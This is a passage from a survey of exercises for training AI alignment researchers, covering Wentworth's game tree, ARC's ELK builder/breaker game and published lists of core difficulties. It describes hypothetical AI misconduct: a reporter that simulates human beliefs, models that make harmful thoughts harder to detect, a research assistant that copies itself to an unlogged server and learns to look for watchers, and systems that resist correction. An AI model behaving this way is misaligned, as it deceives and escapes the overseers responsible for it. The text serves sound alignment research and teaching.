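The last step, when the players merge similar failures, requires the most judgment. Another reader could conclude from the same branch that the recurring failure is a lack of exact definitions for "successor", "values" and "effort", and recommend mathematical work on agency. Someone who saw a failure to detect goals would instead recommend looking inside networks. The players can't tell from the tree which description is better, and a mentor who helps with the merging can easily supply the answer.

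### Why start with a whole plan

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen recommends the same kind of game and tells beginners to play it mainly on complete plans for a useful, safe AGI, because otherwise they won't learn about "shell games". In a shell game, a street performer moves a pea between cups so that it is never under the one the player picks. People can likewise move the difficulty in an alignment plan around so that it never seems to be in the part being examined.

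Suppose a plan has an AI scientist, an AI monitor that watches it, and a person who reads the monitor's reports. A critic asks why the scientist is safe, and the proposer points to the monitor. The critic asks how the monitor will recognize a danger it doesn't understand, and the proposer says the scientist must explain its ideas. The critic asks why those explanations would be honest, and the proposer points to the monitor again. A newcomer who works only on the monitor could spend a year improving it without noticing that the argument is circular, because they would take honest explanations for granted.

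Benson-Tilsen suggests breaking about five proposals, doing something else for a while, and then inventing one or two of your own and breaking those along with more from the literature. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and considers this among his most important advice.

He also wants people to generalize boldly when a plan fails, by proposing a claim of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X" and then looking for a plan that works without X. This reverses the game and is a useful check on a supposed taut constraint. For example, the branch above suggests that no plan can work unless its designers can find out what the system is trying to do. An opponent might reply with a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, since nobody needs to know the aims of a system that can't act on them. The constraint's defender then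 has to argue that such narrow tools won't be enough, and that claim can be investigated on its own.

### The 2022 course

Wentworth taught the game tree to two groups of MATS participants in 2022. During a three-week training period that summer, he had about 15 people write a single tree as a giant nested list. He found the result "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. In *MATS Models*, he says it might have helped to assign people to attack proposals or to use sticky notes on a wall.

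The second course, late in the year, lasted six weeks. According to *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, participants met online four times a week, usually for about an hour. That comes to 24 sessions, or roughly three working days of teaching. On the second day, participants worked on the game tree in groups of two or three, and Wentworth asked for breadth rather than depth.

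The next three weeks trained other skills. Participants ran experiments on a small image classifier, wrote an explanation of a mathematical topic slightly beyond their grasp, and turned intuitive concepts into formal definitions. One session applied the same propose-and-break method to a single concept, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Each group wrote a definition. Everyone then chose one to sharpen or find mistakes in, and asked what would go wrong if people relied on it heavily. None of them thought they had found the right definition.

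In week 5, participants read published objections to the strategies they found most promising, built a second tree, and picked out the failures that kept recurring. The next day, they looked for existing evidence about a strategy by finding its closest counterpart in ordinary life, which for debate between AI systems was a jury trial. Juries often reach false conclusions, which Wentworth considers a bad sign for debate. The participant who wrote the account was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear the best case for debate before dismissing it. That caution seems right, because debate's supporters can change the rules and train the debaters, while a court cannot train its lawyers.

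In week 6, after a session on Hamming's question, participants presented their plans to Wentworth for feedback. The participant enjoyed this, but thought most of the value came from learning what Wentworth found interesting, which people could also learn by reading his posts. Learning a mentor's taste is useful, but a newcomer who can predict which plans Wentworth will like may not have learned where the hard part is.

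### Removing the limits on computing

On the third day, Wentworth asked participants to imagine a computer on a USB stick that returns the output of any program within microseconds, however many steps the program takes. They then chose one of six programs to write. One had to take instructions in English, ask a reasonable number of questions, and do what the user meant. Another had to find the structures inside a neural network that represent human concepts and identify the concept each represents. All six programs had to keep working in conditions very different from those of their training.

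Participants could start with rough code and leave a function blank, with a comment saying what it should do. Wentworth thought it especially valuable to decide each blank function's inputs and outputs, even if nobody knew how it worked. He also advised choosing a task that seemed moderately confusing.

The imaginary computer makes it easier to see what people don't understand, because they can no longer blame a lack of computing power. For example, with unlimited speed, the program that finds human concepts in a network could try every possible way of reading the network's internal state. But it would need a test to recognize the reading that shows where the diamond is. If the test is agreement with human labels, a reading that predicts what people will say passes just as well as one that tracks the diamond. The programmer still doesn't know what test to write, even with unlimited speed,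 and finding that test is the problem to work on.

The participant who described the course never got that far. They didn't have a good sense of what such a computer could help with and couldn't think of a concrete way to start any of the programs, so they met no obstacles to learn from. They could imagine the exercise being useful to someone past this stage, but weren't sure how to get there.

### Stricter rules

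In *MATS Models*, Wentworth calls his exercise notably similar to one that Christiano uses. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe it as a game between a builder and a breaker. Their report sets out the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. They applied the game to a single problem, ELK, and gave it stricter rules:

- The builder proposes a way to train a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions about what the model knows.
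- The breaker describes a possible case, including how the model and the people reason in it.
- The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that it might produce instead.
- The builder can argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would favor the honest reporter after all. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

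The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, because the authors want a method that works in the worst case. But they do require a clear-cut failure, in which the model understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one.

In the story of the diamond and the camera, the honest reporter translates what the model has worked out into human terms. The dishonest one, the "human simulator", works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge a scene correctly, so training on easy scenes can't separate them. If the people labeling the scenes make a mistake, the simulator copies it and scores better than the honest reporter. The authors then took the builder's side and tried to fix this:

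| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter only on scenes that people can judge with confidence. | The human simulator gives the same answers on those scenes. |
| Have one person operate the vault and try to fool another, then use the operator's labels. | A simulator that considers every trick a person could think of matches those labels too. It still misses tricks that no person knows. |
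| Have AI assistants teach the operator new science, so that the labels cover more tricks. | Teaching people what the model knows may take far more computing than training the model did. |
| Search for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. | The best picture may have no place in it for a "diamond" or a "robber", so nobody can use it to label anything. |

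The last reply leads to ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts in a model to the concepts people use. This can be easy if the model records what is at every point in space, because a simple rule can turn that record into "the diamond is in the vault". It becomes hard if the model predicts the footage without using anything like objects. The authors then tried penalizing the human simulator during training for being complicated, being slow, or relying too much on the predicted footage. None of these penalties solved the problem, although they thought a clever set of training questions might still make the slowness penalty work.

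This version helps newcomers because the breaker has to say exactly what the bad reporter does, so vague objections don't count. Theorists can also play many rounds without waiting for an experiment. The version's weakness is the worst-case rule. Suppose a scheme faces three independent objections, each with a 10 percent chance of applying to real systems. The scheme would work about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but the breaker needs only one objection to win. A newcomer who practices only this way may discard promising schemes too early, or confuse "this could fail" with "this will fail". They may also neglect objections that an experiment could settle. Christiano and colleagues avoided that mistake, writing that nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches, and that these would probably be useful in practice.

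They were also careful about what their taut constraint showed, saying they did not know whether ontology identification was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. The other main difficulty they named was that a trained model might itself contain something that pursues goals. They distrusted research that assumes one of these difficulties away to work on the other, since both lines of work could miss an important part of the problem. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's worry about shell games, although their own exercise started from one part of alignment.

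*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky's summary of a conversation with Soares, describes a narrower game. Soares believes that training an AI to do scientific research good enough to make a real difference would be dangerous by default. In his game, one player names something harmful that the AI does after deployment. The other replies that a system that crude would have made the same mistake in training and been penalized. The first player must then find a subtler failure, or something simpler that the AI could have learned while still passing training.

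For example, suppose the first player says that an AI research assistant will copy itself to an outside server. The second says that the training penalized this. The first replies that the assistant may have learned only to avoid servers that log their visitors. The second adds unlogged servers to the training, with someone secretly watching, and the first suggests that the assistant has learned to look for watchers. The first player wins if the second can continue only by assuming unlikely training data. The second wins if the first has to claim that the AI learned an unnatural concept, or if the failure would come so late that people could already have used the AI to end the danger from other AI projects.

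These winning conditions give newcomers more to argue about than ARC's worst-case rule does, because both players have to judge what is plausible. But people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which concepts are natural for an AI to learn, which is the question the game was supposed to help them with.

### What participants took away

The participant's day-by-day account is the most detailed evidence about the 2022 course, and it is favorable. They valued the experience, planned to repeat several exercises, and learned that they preferred theory and writing to experiments. On the first day, Wentworth asked pairs to find something about alignment they disagreed on, discuss it for ten minutes, then repeat with new partners and new disagreements. The participant noticed that they had few views of their own to defend. They found that the game tree also required knowing proposals and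 their weaknesses from memory, and suggested that beginners look up descriptions while they play.

This suggests that the exercise sharpens judgment in people who already have some knowledge and may also reveal who has it. Both are useful, but neither amounts to teaching judgment to a beginner.

Others also got stuck in experiment week, and another participant recalled that the group had struggled to finish the same exercises in the time available. Commenting on the account, Wentworth agreed that many exercises needed more time and attention than he had given them. He said that people can't reliably tell in advance which ones will help, so they have to try them all. He thought he had run only one workshop badly, in which participants were supposed to state a conjecture and prove it. Many turned an intuitive idea into a formal definition but never said what followed from it, so they had no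 claim to prove.

The course did include practice with clear feedback. Wentworth put a curved toy-car track on a table, and groups had to work out where to place a cup on the floor to catch a metal ball rolling off the track. They could ask for measurements and had to succeed in as few tries as possible. Each try showed whether they had placed the cup correctly. A game tree has no comparable test, because the players stop when they run out of objections.

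Wentworth had already written in *MATS Models* that he had no idea how often people should repeat the workshops, or whether the workshops teach lasting skills. He knew only that people said they got a lot of value from doing each one once. Such reports can't show whether participants later chose better problems, since people often enjoy a workshop and then forget what it taught.

He thinks it would take more like a year than a few weeks to produce researchers with skills like his own, and that the course lacked both technical knowledge and practice on famous unsolved problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several, including factoring large numbers quickly, the Collatz conjecture (a simple unproved claim about sequences of whole numbers), and beating the financial markets. The aim must be to solve the problem outright, even though the attempt will probably fail. He says this teaches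 people to look early for feedback from the world and to seek a real insight when standard tools don't work. Self-deception is also easier to catch on these problems than in alignment, because anyone can test a factoring method on a large number.

### The problem or the reading list

If players keep running into the same failure, the alignment problem itself may be the cause. But the cause may also be that they read about that failure beforehand, or proposed plans so similar that one flaw breaks them all.

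Wentworth argues for the first explanation. He says that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, another alignment theorist, reached ontology identification by very different paths. He adds that Christiano got there within months of adopting the builder/breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. This would be strong evidence if the three had worked in isolation, but Christiano and colleagues write that many researchers had described similar problems as central to alignment over the previous ten years. Christiano therefore probably knew of the problem before he started, though he may still have been right to focus on it.

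The week 5 tree is weaker evidence, since the participants had just read a set of published objections. Even *Alignment Game Tree* contains borrowed ideas. One of its proposals has people supervise a slightly smarter AI, which helps them supervise the next, and so on. A critic asked what would happen in a "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point at which an AI's capabilities generalize widely and its alignment does not. The group conceded that this would break the proposal. They then tried to rescue it by assuming that AI would improve slowly, so whether it survived depended on a forecast they could not check in the exercise.

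ARC ran the method on a larger scale in early 2022, when it offered prizes for new answers to ELK. An entrant could win without solving ELK, by finding a strategy that would force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

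One winning idea used a series of robberies in which a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time. In the tenth robbery, the screen goes up too quickly for the camera to catch it. An honest reporter's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth robberies, because almost nothing has changed in the vault, but the human simulator's answer switches to "the diamond is safe." Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the world barely changes. The Alignment Research Center replied that a model might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes what is stored but reverses its meaning. The honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

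About one proposal in six won a prize, so people outside ARC could clearly play the game usefully. This doesn't show that the contest taught them to, because the winners included established researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and Abram Demski. The organizers could sort about 90 percent of the proposals into a few families, each with its own counterexamples, and said the proposals converged more than they had expected.

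This convergence is hard to interpret. All the entrants worked from the same report, which already listed the counterexamples they had to get past, so shared reading explains much of it. The entries also show that people facing the same question tend to think of the same few plans. A newcomer who breaks ten plans from one family may mistake that family's weakness for a feature of the whole problem.

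A mentor could test these explanations by splitting newcomers into groups that read different things, or nothing, before they build their trees. If a constraint appears in every group's trees, it probably doesn't come from the reading. The mentor could also add one bad objection to a group's reading and see whether the group reports it as a taut constraint. To vary the plans, the mentor could have some groups leave out any proposal that trains a model on human feedback.

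None of these tests would show whether a recurring failure can be overcome. Mentors could have newcomers practice that judgment on old ciphers, because the results are already known. Newcomers would attack some ciphers that experts later broke and some that have survived, and say which have a fatal flaw before looking up the results. Skill with ciphers might not carry over to alignment, but the mentor would learn which newcomers can tell a fatal flaw from a fixable one.

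## Published lists of core difficulties as a curriculum

In a propose-and-break exercise, newcomers look for failures themselves. A mentor can also give them a list of difficulties that someone else has found. This is much faster, but newcomers may absorb that person's beliefs about AI without seeing which items on the list depend on those beliefs.

### Yudkowsky's 43 lethalities

The best-known list is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and published it after several failed attempts to write a better one. In nine of its 43 items, he argues that humanity can't avoid the problem and that the first serious failure will be fatal. Another 27 cover technical difficulties, and the last seven cover the state of the field.

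Yudkowsky assumes that readers already accept orthogonality, the claim that a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that carried out some very large task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think alignment is impossible, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

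According to *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, Wentworth had his participants read published objections in 2022, including this list, and recommended two parts of it in particular. The 18 items in those parts cover how training shapes a system's goals and whether people can see what is going on inside it.

Item 16 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is about inner alignment. Natural selection selected humans only for how well they passed on their genes, but humans did not come to pursue that goal. They wanted things that used to go with it, such as sex, and later invented contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system hard on an exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective in new conditions. His evidence is one case, though he says it is the only known case. He mentions deep theoretical reasons to expect the same of AI but doesn't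 set them out. In item 15, he predicts that people will "rationalize" reasons why evolution differs from neural network training. A newcomer with a sound objection may therefore learn to distrust it before stating it.

Item 24 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" separates two goals that people often confuse. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody ever needs to correct it. The other is to build an AI that doesn't share all human values but accepts correction. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are too complicated to teach on the first try, and that accepting correction goes against the reasoning that makes a system capable, like teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. Even someone who rejects both conclusions can use the distinction to catch circular reasoning, as when a proposer says that people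 will correct the AI if its values are slightly wrong, and then says that it will let them because its values are good.

Item 27 concerns training a model against a tool that detects its harmful thoughts. The model partly learns to have fewer harmful thoughts and partly learns to have ones that are harder to detect. Suppose a model considers 100 harmful plans and the detector flags 90. The developers train the model until the detector flags nothing. If 60 of the 90 plans have become harmless and 30 have only changed form, the model now considers 40 harmful plans instead of 100, but the developers can no longer see any of them.

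The rest of the list depends on more debatable assumptions. Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", one large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. A commenter replied that many researchers expect slower progress, with early evidence of misalignment and many smaller disasters, and so see no need for a single decisive act. Another suggested dividing the analysis by how fast AI is likely to improve, since people who agreed about speed seemed to disagree about little else. Dividing the list this way would make it easier to teach, because newcomers could see which items to drop if they changed their minds about speed.

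In the last seven items, Yudkowsky says the field isn't making real progress and couldn't recognize progress if it happened. A newcomer who accepts this has little reason to trust most people who might offer to mentor them.

### A list that newcomers wrote

In 2022, a team of Wentworth's MATS participants wanted to attack the hardest part of alignment directly. Before choosing a project, they argued in a shared document about what that part was. The edited result, *The Core of the Alignment Problem is*, gives ten answers, each with a short case and supporting assumptions, which the participants called cruxes.

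The ten answers overlap heavily. In one example, developers train a robot to pick strawberries, but it learns to put red things in a shiny metal container. Outside training, it pulls off someone's nose and throws it at a lamppost. The participants classed this as a learned goal that differs from the training objective. It would also fit under distribution shift, the change from training conditions to new ones, or under the difficulty of making a system's goal refer to a particular thing in the world, such as strawberries. The participants concluded that distribution shift best described the core difficulty because it helped explain several of the others, but said that readers should value the ten framings more than the verdict.

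One reader objected that a crux is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it, not just a claim that supports the conclusion. The participants agreed that they had misused the term. For instance, one of their cruxes under distribution shift was that researchers can come to understand how models generalize well enough to get guarantees. If they can't, distribution shift is just as central but a worse problem to work on. The participants had confused where the difficulty lies with what to do next, an easy mistake because they had a project to choose.

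The same reader doubted that designers should express corrigibility as a utility function. The participants agreed in retrospect and said they had used that form because they had spent time on MIRI's corrigibility paper. So newcomers who write their own list can still inherit someone else's framing.

### Problems that might outlast alignment

Wei Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* in November 2025, partly because readers of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* had asked for examples. It has 25 main entries under four headings. Most are a few words long and refer to his earlier writing, so a newcomer has to look elsewhere for the arguments.

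Many of the entries on Dai's list would remain problems even if developers could make an AI do what they intended. They include conflicts between people's values, the possibility that power granted by AI will corrupt its holders, and unanswered questions about what moral claims mean. Dai also thinks that AI systems must be competent at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research. A newcomer who accepts this list as a guide to the hard part has to believe that a catastrophe could still happen after alignment in the ordinary sense is solved.

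When a reader asked whether anyone outside the circle around MIRI had made progress on these problems, Dai could not think of much. He said that faster progress mattered less to him than getting decision-makers and voters to understand the problems. He felt somewhat hopeless about explaining them all, even with the greatest plausible effort. His fallback was to persuade decision-makers that important problems they can't yet understand probably exist.

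### A list with funding attached

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* puts the fund at over £15 million and says UK AISI deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Projects must address one of two challenges, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes as preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try to.

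The areas belong to existing academic fields, so a mathematician or economist can start from a field they know. Researchers in complexity theory, for instance, would look for guarantees and impossibility results about schemes in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is more detailed. It gives a summary of each topic, reasons it matters, open problems with references, and new questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

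One of these questions is how quickly models forget safety constraints when developers keep training them on other tasks. A newcomer could train a small model to refuse certain requests, train it further on unrelated tasks, and count how often it still refuses. They could probably have a first result within weeks. The institute also asks for a mathematical upper limit on the rate of forgetting, which is much harder to find because it would have to hold for tasks nobody has tried.

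Some proposed methods of supervising AI guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 0.1 percent and a system makes a million decisions, 1,000 of them may be dishonest. The institute also asks whether anyone can limit what a system does in those cases. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry that a single failure could be fatal, but in a form that people can start working on. Yudkowsky would presumably add that a capable system might choose which decisions to be dishonest about.

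In its first funding round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5 percent. Its criteria included feasibility and team capability, which are reasonable for public money but favor people who have already made progress and problems on which progress is easy to see. A newcomer is probably more likely to join one of these projects than to win a grant. The institute invites proposals from outside its list and refers readers to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It also admits that it has covered some areas, particularly debate and similar methods of supervision, in much more detail than others.

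### Which items someone could test

Yudkowsky's list consists of claims, so a newcomer can ask whether each one is true. Researchers could test item 27 by training a model against one detector of harmful thoughts, then checking it with a second detector that they had kept out of training. If the training rarely produced harmful thoughts that the first detector missed, the item would lose support for models of that kind. Item 31 is much harder to refute. Yudkowsky warns there that an AI that understands its situation can deceive people about whether it does, so good behavior is never strong evidence against the item.

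In item 33, which Wentworth also recommended, Yudkowsky claims that AI systems don't build their thoughts from human concepts and are alien "on a staggering scale". This fits badly with Wentworth's own idea of natural abstraction, that different minds arrive at similar concepts. The participants who wrote their own list listed natural abstraction as a crux for two of their ten answers, so they at least marked the point as open. A mentor who assigns item 33 could ask newcomers what they would expect to find inside a network if Yudkowsky were right, and what they would expect if Wentworth were right instead.

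Dai and UK AISI mostly list topics and questions, which can't be false but can be less important than they look. A reader of Dai's list suggested testing a problem's importance by assuming an AI that accepts correction and is aligned in the ordinary sense, then trying to write a clear story in which the unsolved problem still causes a catastrophe. People would record how many hours they had spent trying, and the longer they failed, the less weight the problem would deserve. A newcomer could apply this test to an entry such as metaethics. But a failed attempt may only show that the problem is hard to explain, which Dai already says about his entries.

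Yudkowsky gives almost no guidance on where to start. One commenter suggested treating his list as the first draft of a plan for saving the world. Readers would imagine that they were personally responsible for building AGI first and making it go well, and decide what they would do two or six years in advance. They would have to work out how the items relate and say which they would deal with first.

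### Where the lists agree

The table compares the four lists on four difficulties. The last column covers only the learning theory questions.

| Difficulty | Yudkowsky | MATS participants | Dai | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior changes in unfamiliar conditions | Training has to be safe, but the system will work in dangerous conditions | Their choice for the core problem | People, too, may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions | Which design choices decide how a model generalizes |
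| People are unreliable judges | Operators make mistakes, and an AI can deceive them | The AI seizes control of its reward | AI manipulates people, on purpose or by accident | How to reward behavior that people can't judge |
| The system has goals that its designers can't see | Nobody knows how to check for particular inner goals | Two of the ten answers | No entry of its own | Looking for a measurable sign of concealed goals |
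| Unsolved moral philosophy | Not needed for survival | No entry of its own | A large part of the list | Not among the questions |

All four lists include the first two difficulties. This is some evidence that they matter, but the lists aren't independent. The MATS participants, for example, cited Soares's sharp left turn in support of their verdict. People can also agree that a difficulty matters but disagree about what would solve it. Yudkowsky thinks that safe training will almost certainly not carry over to dangerous conditions, while UK AISI asks for a theory that would predict when it does. The last row shows a disagreement about what counts as success. Yudkowsky says that if anyone survives, somebody has solved alignment, while Dai worries about what the survivors will do.

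### What a list teaches

A list helps people recognize known failures quickly. A commenter on the participants' list proposed training an AI to keep its effects on the world small, so that it would leave things as it found them. Someone replied with three difficulties: "impact" has to be defined precisely, the aim has to be put into the system so that it lasts outside training, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek power. They added that the first two roughly match the list's division into outer and inner alignment. A newcomer could take weeks to work this out from scratch.

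The same proposal also has a flaw that none of the ten headings makes easy to find. Suppose the AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died. The patient's survival changes the world, so an AI that wants to leave the world as it found it has a reason to undo the cure's effects. Once somebody has noticed this flaw, it fits easily under one of the headings, a badly chosen target. But a newcomer who checks the proposal against the headings may quickly find three objections, stop there, and never ask what the AI would do after the cure.

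In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," Yudkowsky says that no authority can supply a list of what people must get right, and that some of his own analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken. He thinks reading his list can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list without prompting, which he doesn't know how to train. A newcomer who hasn't read the list could still try to write their own. They would write down every way they can think of for alignment to fail, then read Yudkowsky's list for the first time and mark which of his items they missed.

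### Whether newcomers should read lists at all

*AGI Ruin* is among the few texts that Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to read. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he says that they can't find out what the problems are by reading, because "There's no list." He argues that the field has failed to solve its problems, state them well, choose between them, or notice which important ones nobody has stated. This applies to every list above, and a longer reading list drawn from the same field would have the same gaps.

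The opposing case is that each new group of newcomers who don't read proposes the same plans. Wentworth titled a September 2022 post "Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas", and most entries to ARC's contest fell into a few families, which also supports this case. In a discussion of ELK, another researcher defended naming difficulties on different grounds. This researcher thought that people should identify the hardest concrete difficulties they can understand and work on those, while accepting that others will turn up, because solving a concrete problem teaches general lessons even if it doesn't solve the whole.

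Benson-Tilsen's complaint that people don't build on what others have learned supports this reply, since nobody can build on work they haven't read. He also recommends breaking proposals from the literature, which means reading about plans that failed. His objection is stronger against lists of core problems than against lists of failed plans, because someone can show why a particular plan fails but nobody can show that a list of core problems is complete.

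Benson-Tilsen has also written a list, "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty". He describes it as a compressed collection of some of the core challenges and warns that it probably won't be very useful to his readers. "The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL" proposed a single core problem, making reinforcement learning robust. A commenter replied that there were several and linked to Benson-Tilsen's collection as "a very partial list".

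Vivek Hebbar, a MATS mentor, wrote a set of alignment problems as exercises, a format between giving people a list of difficulties and having them start from nothing. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* recommends them because they direct people to core problems while encouraging them to develop their own ideas and put their confusions into words. The exercises were hard enough that good answers would count as research, and MIRI planned to award prizes. Applicants who wanted to work with Hebbar and Soares also had to answer them, which gave those applicants a reason to guess what the two already believed.

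## Will trial and error fail where it matters?

The difficulties on these lists would matter much less if developers could deal with each one as it appeared. Engineers usually work this way. They try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again, which Wentworth calls iterative design. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should concentrate on the possible futures, or "worlds", in which this method breaks down:

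1. Iterative design works well in most technical fields.
2. If it also works for alignment, people can find and fix the problems with advanced AI, and humanity probably survives.
3. So if AI does kill everyone, iterative design has probably failed for some reason.
4. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk should therefore mostly work on worlds where it fails.

The second step has exceptions. One reader pointed out that an AI could do exactly what its owner wants when the owner wants to kill everyone. But most of the dispute is about the last step. Even if nearly all the danger lies in one kind of world, a researcher may be able to do more good in another.

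### How iterative design can fail

Trial and error could fail for two well-known reasons. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, developers may have to get the first system after the jump right on the first try. An AI might also behave well in order to deceive them. Wentworth thinks that simpler problems, which require neither a jump nor a deceptive AI, are more robust reasons to expect trial and error to fail.

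The simplest way trial and error can fail is that people hide problems while trying to fix them. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect. Human raters overlook some kinds of mistakes, so training on their ratings removes the mistakes they notice and favors the ones they miss. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes for this reason.

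Companies reward people for hiding problems all the time, and Wentworth argues that the truth often comes out only after a disaster. In his view, humanity has survived this because twentieth-century technology made it hard for any disaster to kill everyone.

People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The generator works, they publish the plans, and the world gets cheap, clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have told them this if they had asked, but their original request didn't call for it. They could have tested the generator for years without finding out, because the danger doesn't appear in normal use.

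A reader asked what would happen if the person asked the model a broader question, such as whether it was wise to share the plans. That would probably have helped here. Wentworth replied that relying on an AI to suggest the right questions fails for several other reasons, one of which is that people may be unable to check its answers. He illustrates this with a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, coal and sulfur. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them. To test the powder himself, he would have to mix explosives using instructions from an AI he has no reason to trust.

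Paul Christiano thinks this situation is less common. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, he writes that in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. The lord struggles partly because Wentworth gives him no chemists. An AI company would have many experts, though they might be in the lord's position if the AI's science were far enough ahead of theirs.

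Some harms also take too long to appear. Wentworth's essay gives the example of leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly and did its damage over decades. A commenter objected that its inventors knew it was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, better tests would have done little to prevent the damage.

Finally, trial and error improves only what people can measure. Wentworth takes this point from Christiano, who compares two ways of influencing a voter called Bob. A campaigner can try different messages and count which ones get Bob to vote for Alice. No similar count shows whether the campaigner has helped Bob work out if he *should* vote for her. Similarly, a police force can learn by experiment how to reduce reported crime, and may do it by discouraging people from reporting it. Wentworth considers this the most fundamental failure, because engineers in other fields usually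 know what they want, while working out what people want is a central problem in alignment. He drew a stronger conclusion from the point than Christiano, who, according to a commenter, thinks the effect is far less important than Wentworth does.

### What one more researcher adds

An invented model helps test the last step of the argument. Suppose there are three kinds of world, easy, middle and hard, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary trial and error almost always succeeds in easy worlds, succeeds in middle worlds only if people put enough extra work into it, and fails in hard worlds however much work they do.

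Suppose one researcher spends a year on iterable work, meaning work on problems they can see, fix and test again. This adds 0.0001 to the chance of survival in easy worlds, 0.001 in middle worlds and nothing in hard worlds, for an average of 0.00035 (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.001). A year on the hard part helps only in hard worlds, which have a probability of 0.2, so to beat the iterable work it must add more than 0.00175 there (0.00035 / 0.2). That is 1.75 times what the iterable work adds in a middle world.

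The answer changes a good deal with the probabilities:

| Probability of easy / middle / hard worlds | Average gain from a year of iterable work | Gain in hard worlds that a year on the hard part needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.00035 | 0.00175 |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.00022 | 0.00037 |
| 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.95 | 0.000014 | 0.000015 |

Someone who accepts the probabilities in the second row should choose the hard part even if they expect to make only about a fifth of the progress that the first row would require. They still have to expect some progress, so the tractability argument applies here too. Two people who agree on every probability in the table can still give a newcomer opposite advice if they disagree about whether the newcomer can make progress in hard worlds.

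The middle worlds also matter a great deal, supplying 0.0003 of the 0.00035 in the first row, or about 86 percent of the value of iterable work. A commenter made essentially this criticism of Wentworth's essay in 2022, calling its argument structurally invalid because it assumes that iterative design either works or fails. If its success is a matter of degree, more work on RLHF might determine whether humanity survives.

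Wentworth replied that companies do iterative design anyway. Customers complain about faults, engineers record and fix bugs, and companies pay people to test their products. An alignment researcher who does more of the same makes a difference only if humanity would otherwise have narrowly failed, which he thinks is very unlikely. He puts nearly all the probability on worlds where iterative design fails, and expects ordinary commercial work to be enough in the others. The third row shows roughly what this view implies. On those figures, even a tiny chance of progress on the hard part is worth taking.

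The commenter answered that the middle worlds could be the best place to work even if they made up only 5 percent of the total. The model partly supports this, because middle worlds at a probability of 0.05 contribute 0.00005, as much as easy worlds do at a probability of 0.5. Middle worlds would therefore deserve attention from anyone who thought hard worlds unlikely, but not from Wentworth, who thinks hard worlds nearly certain.

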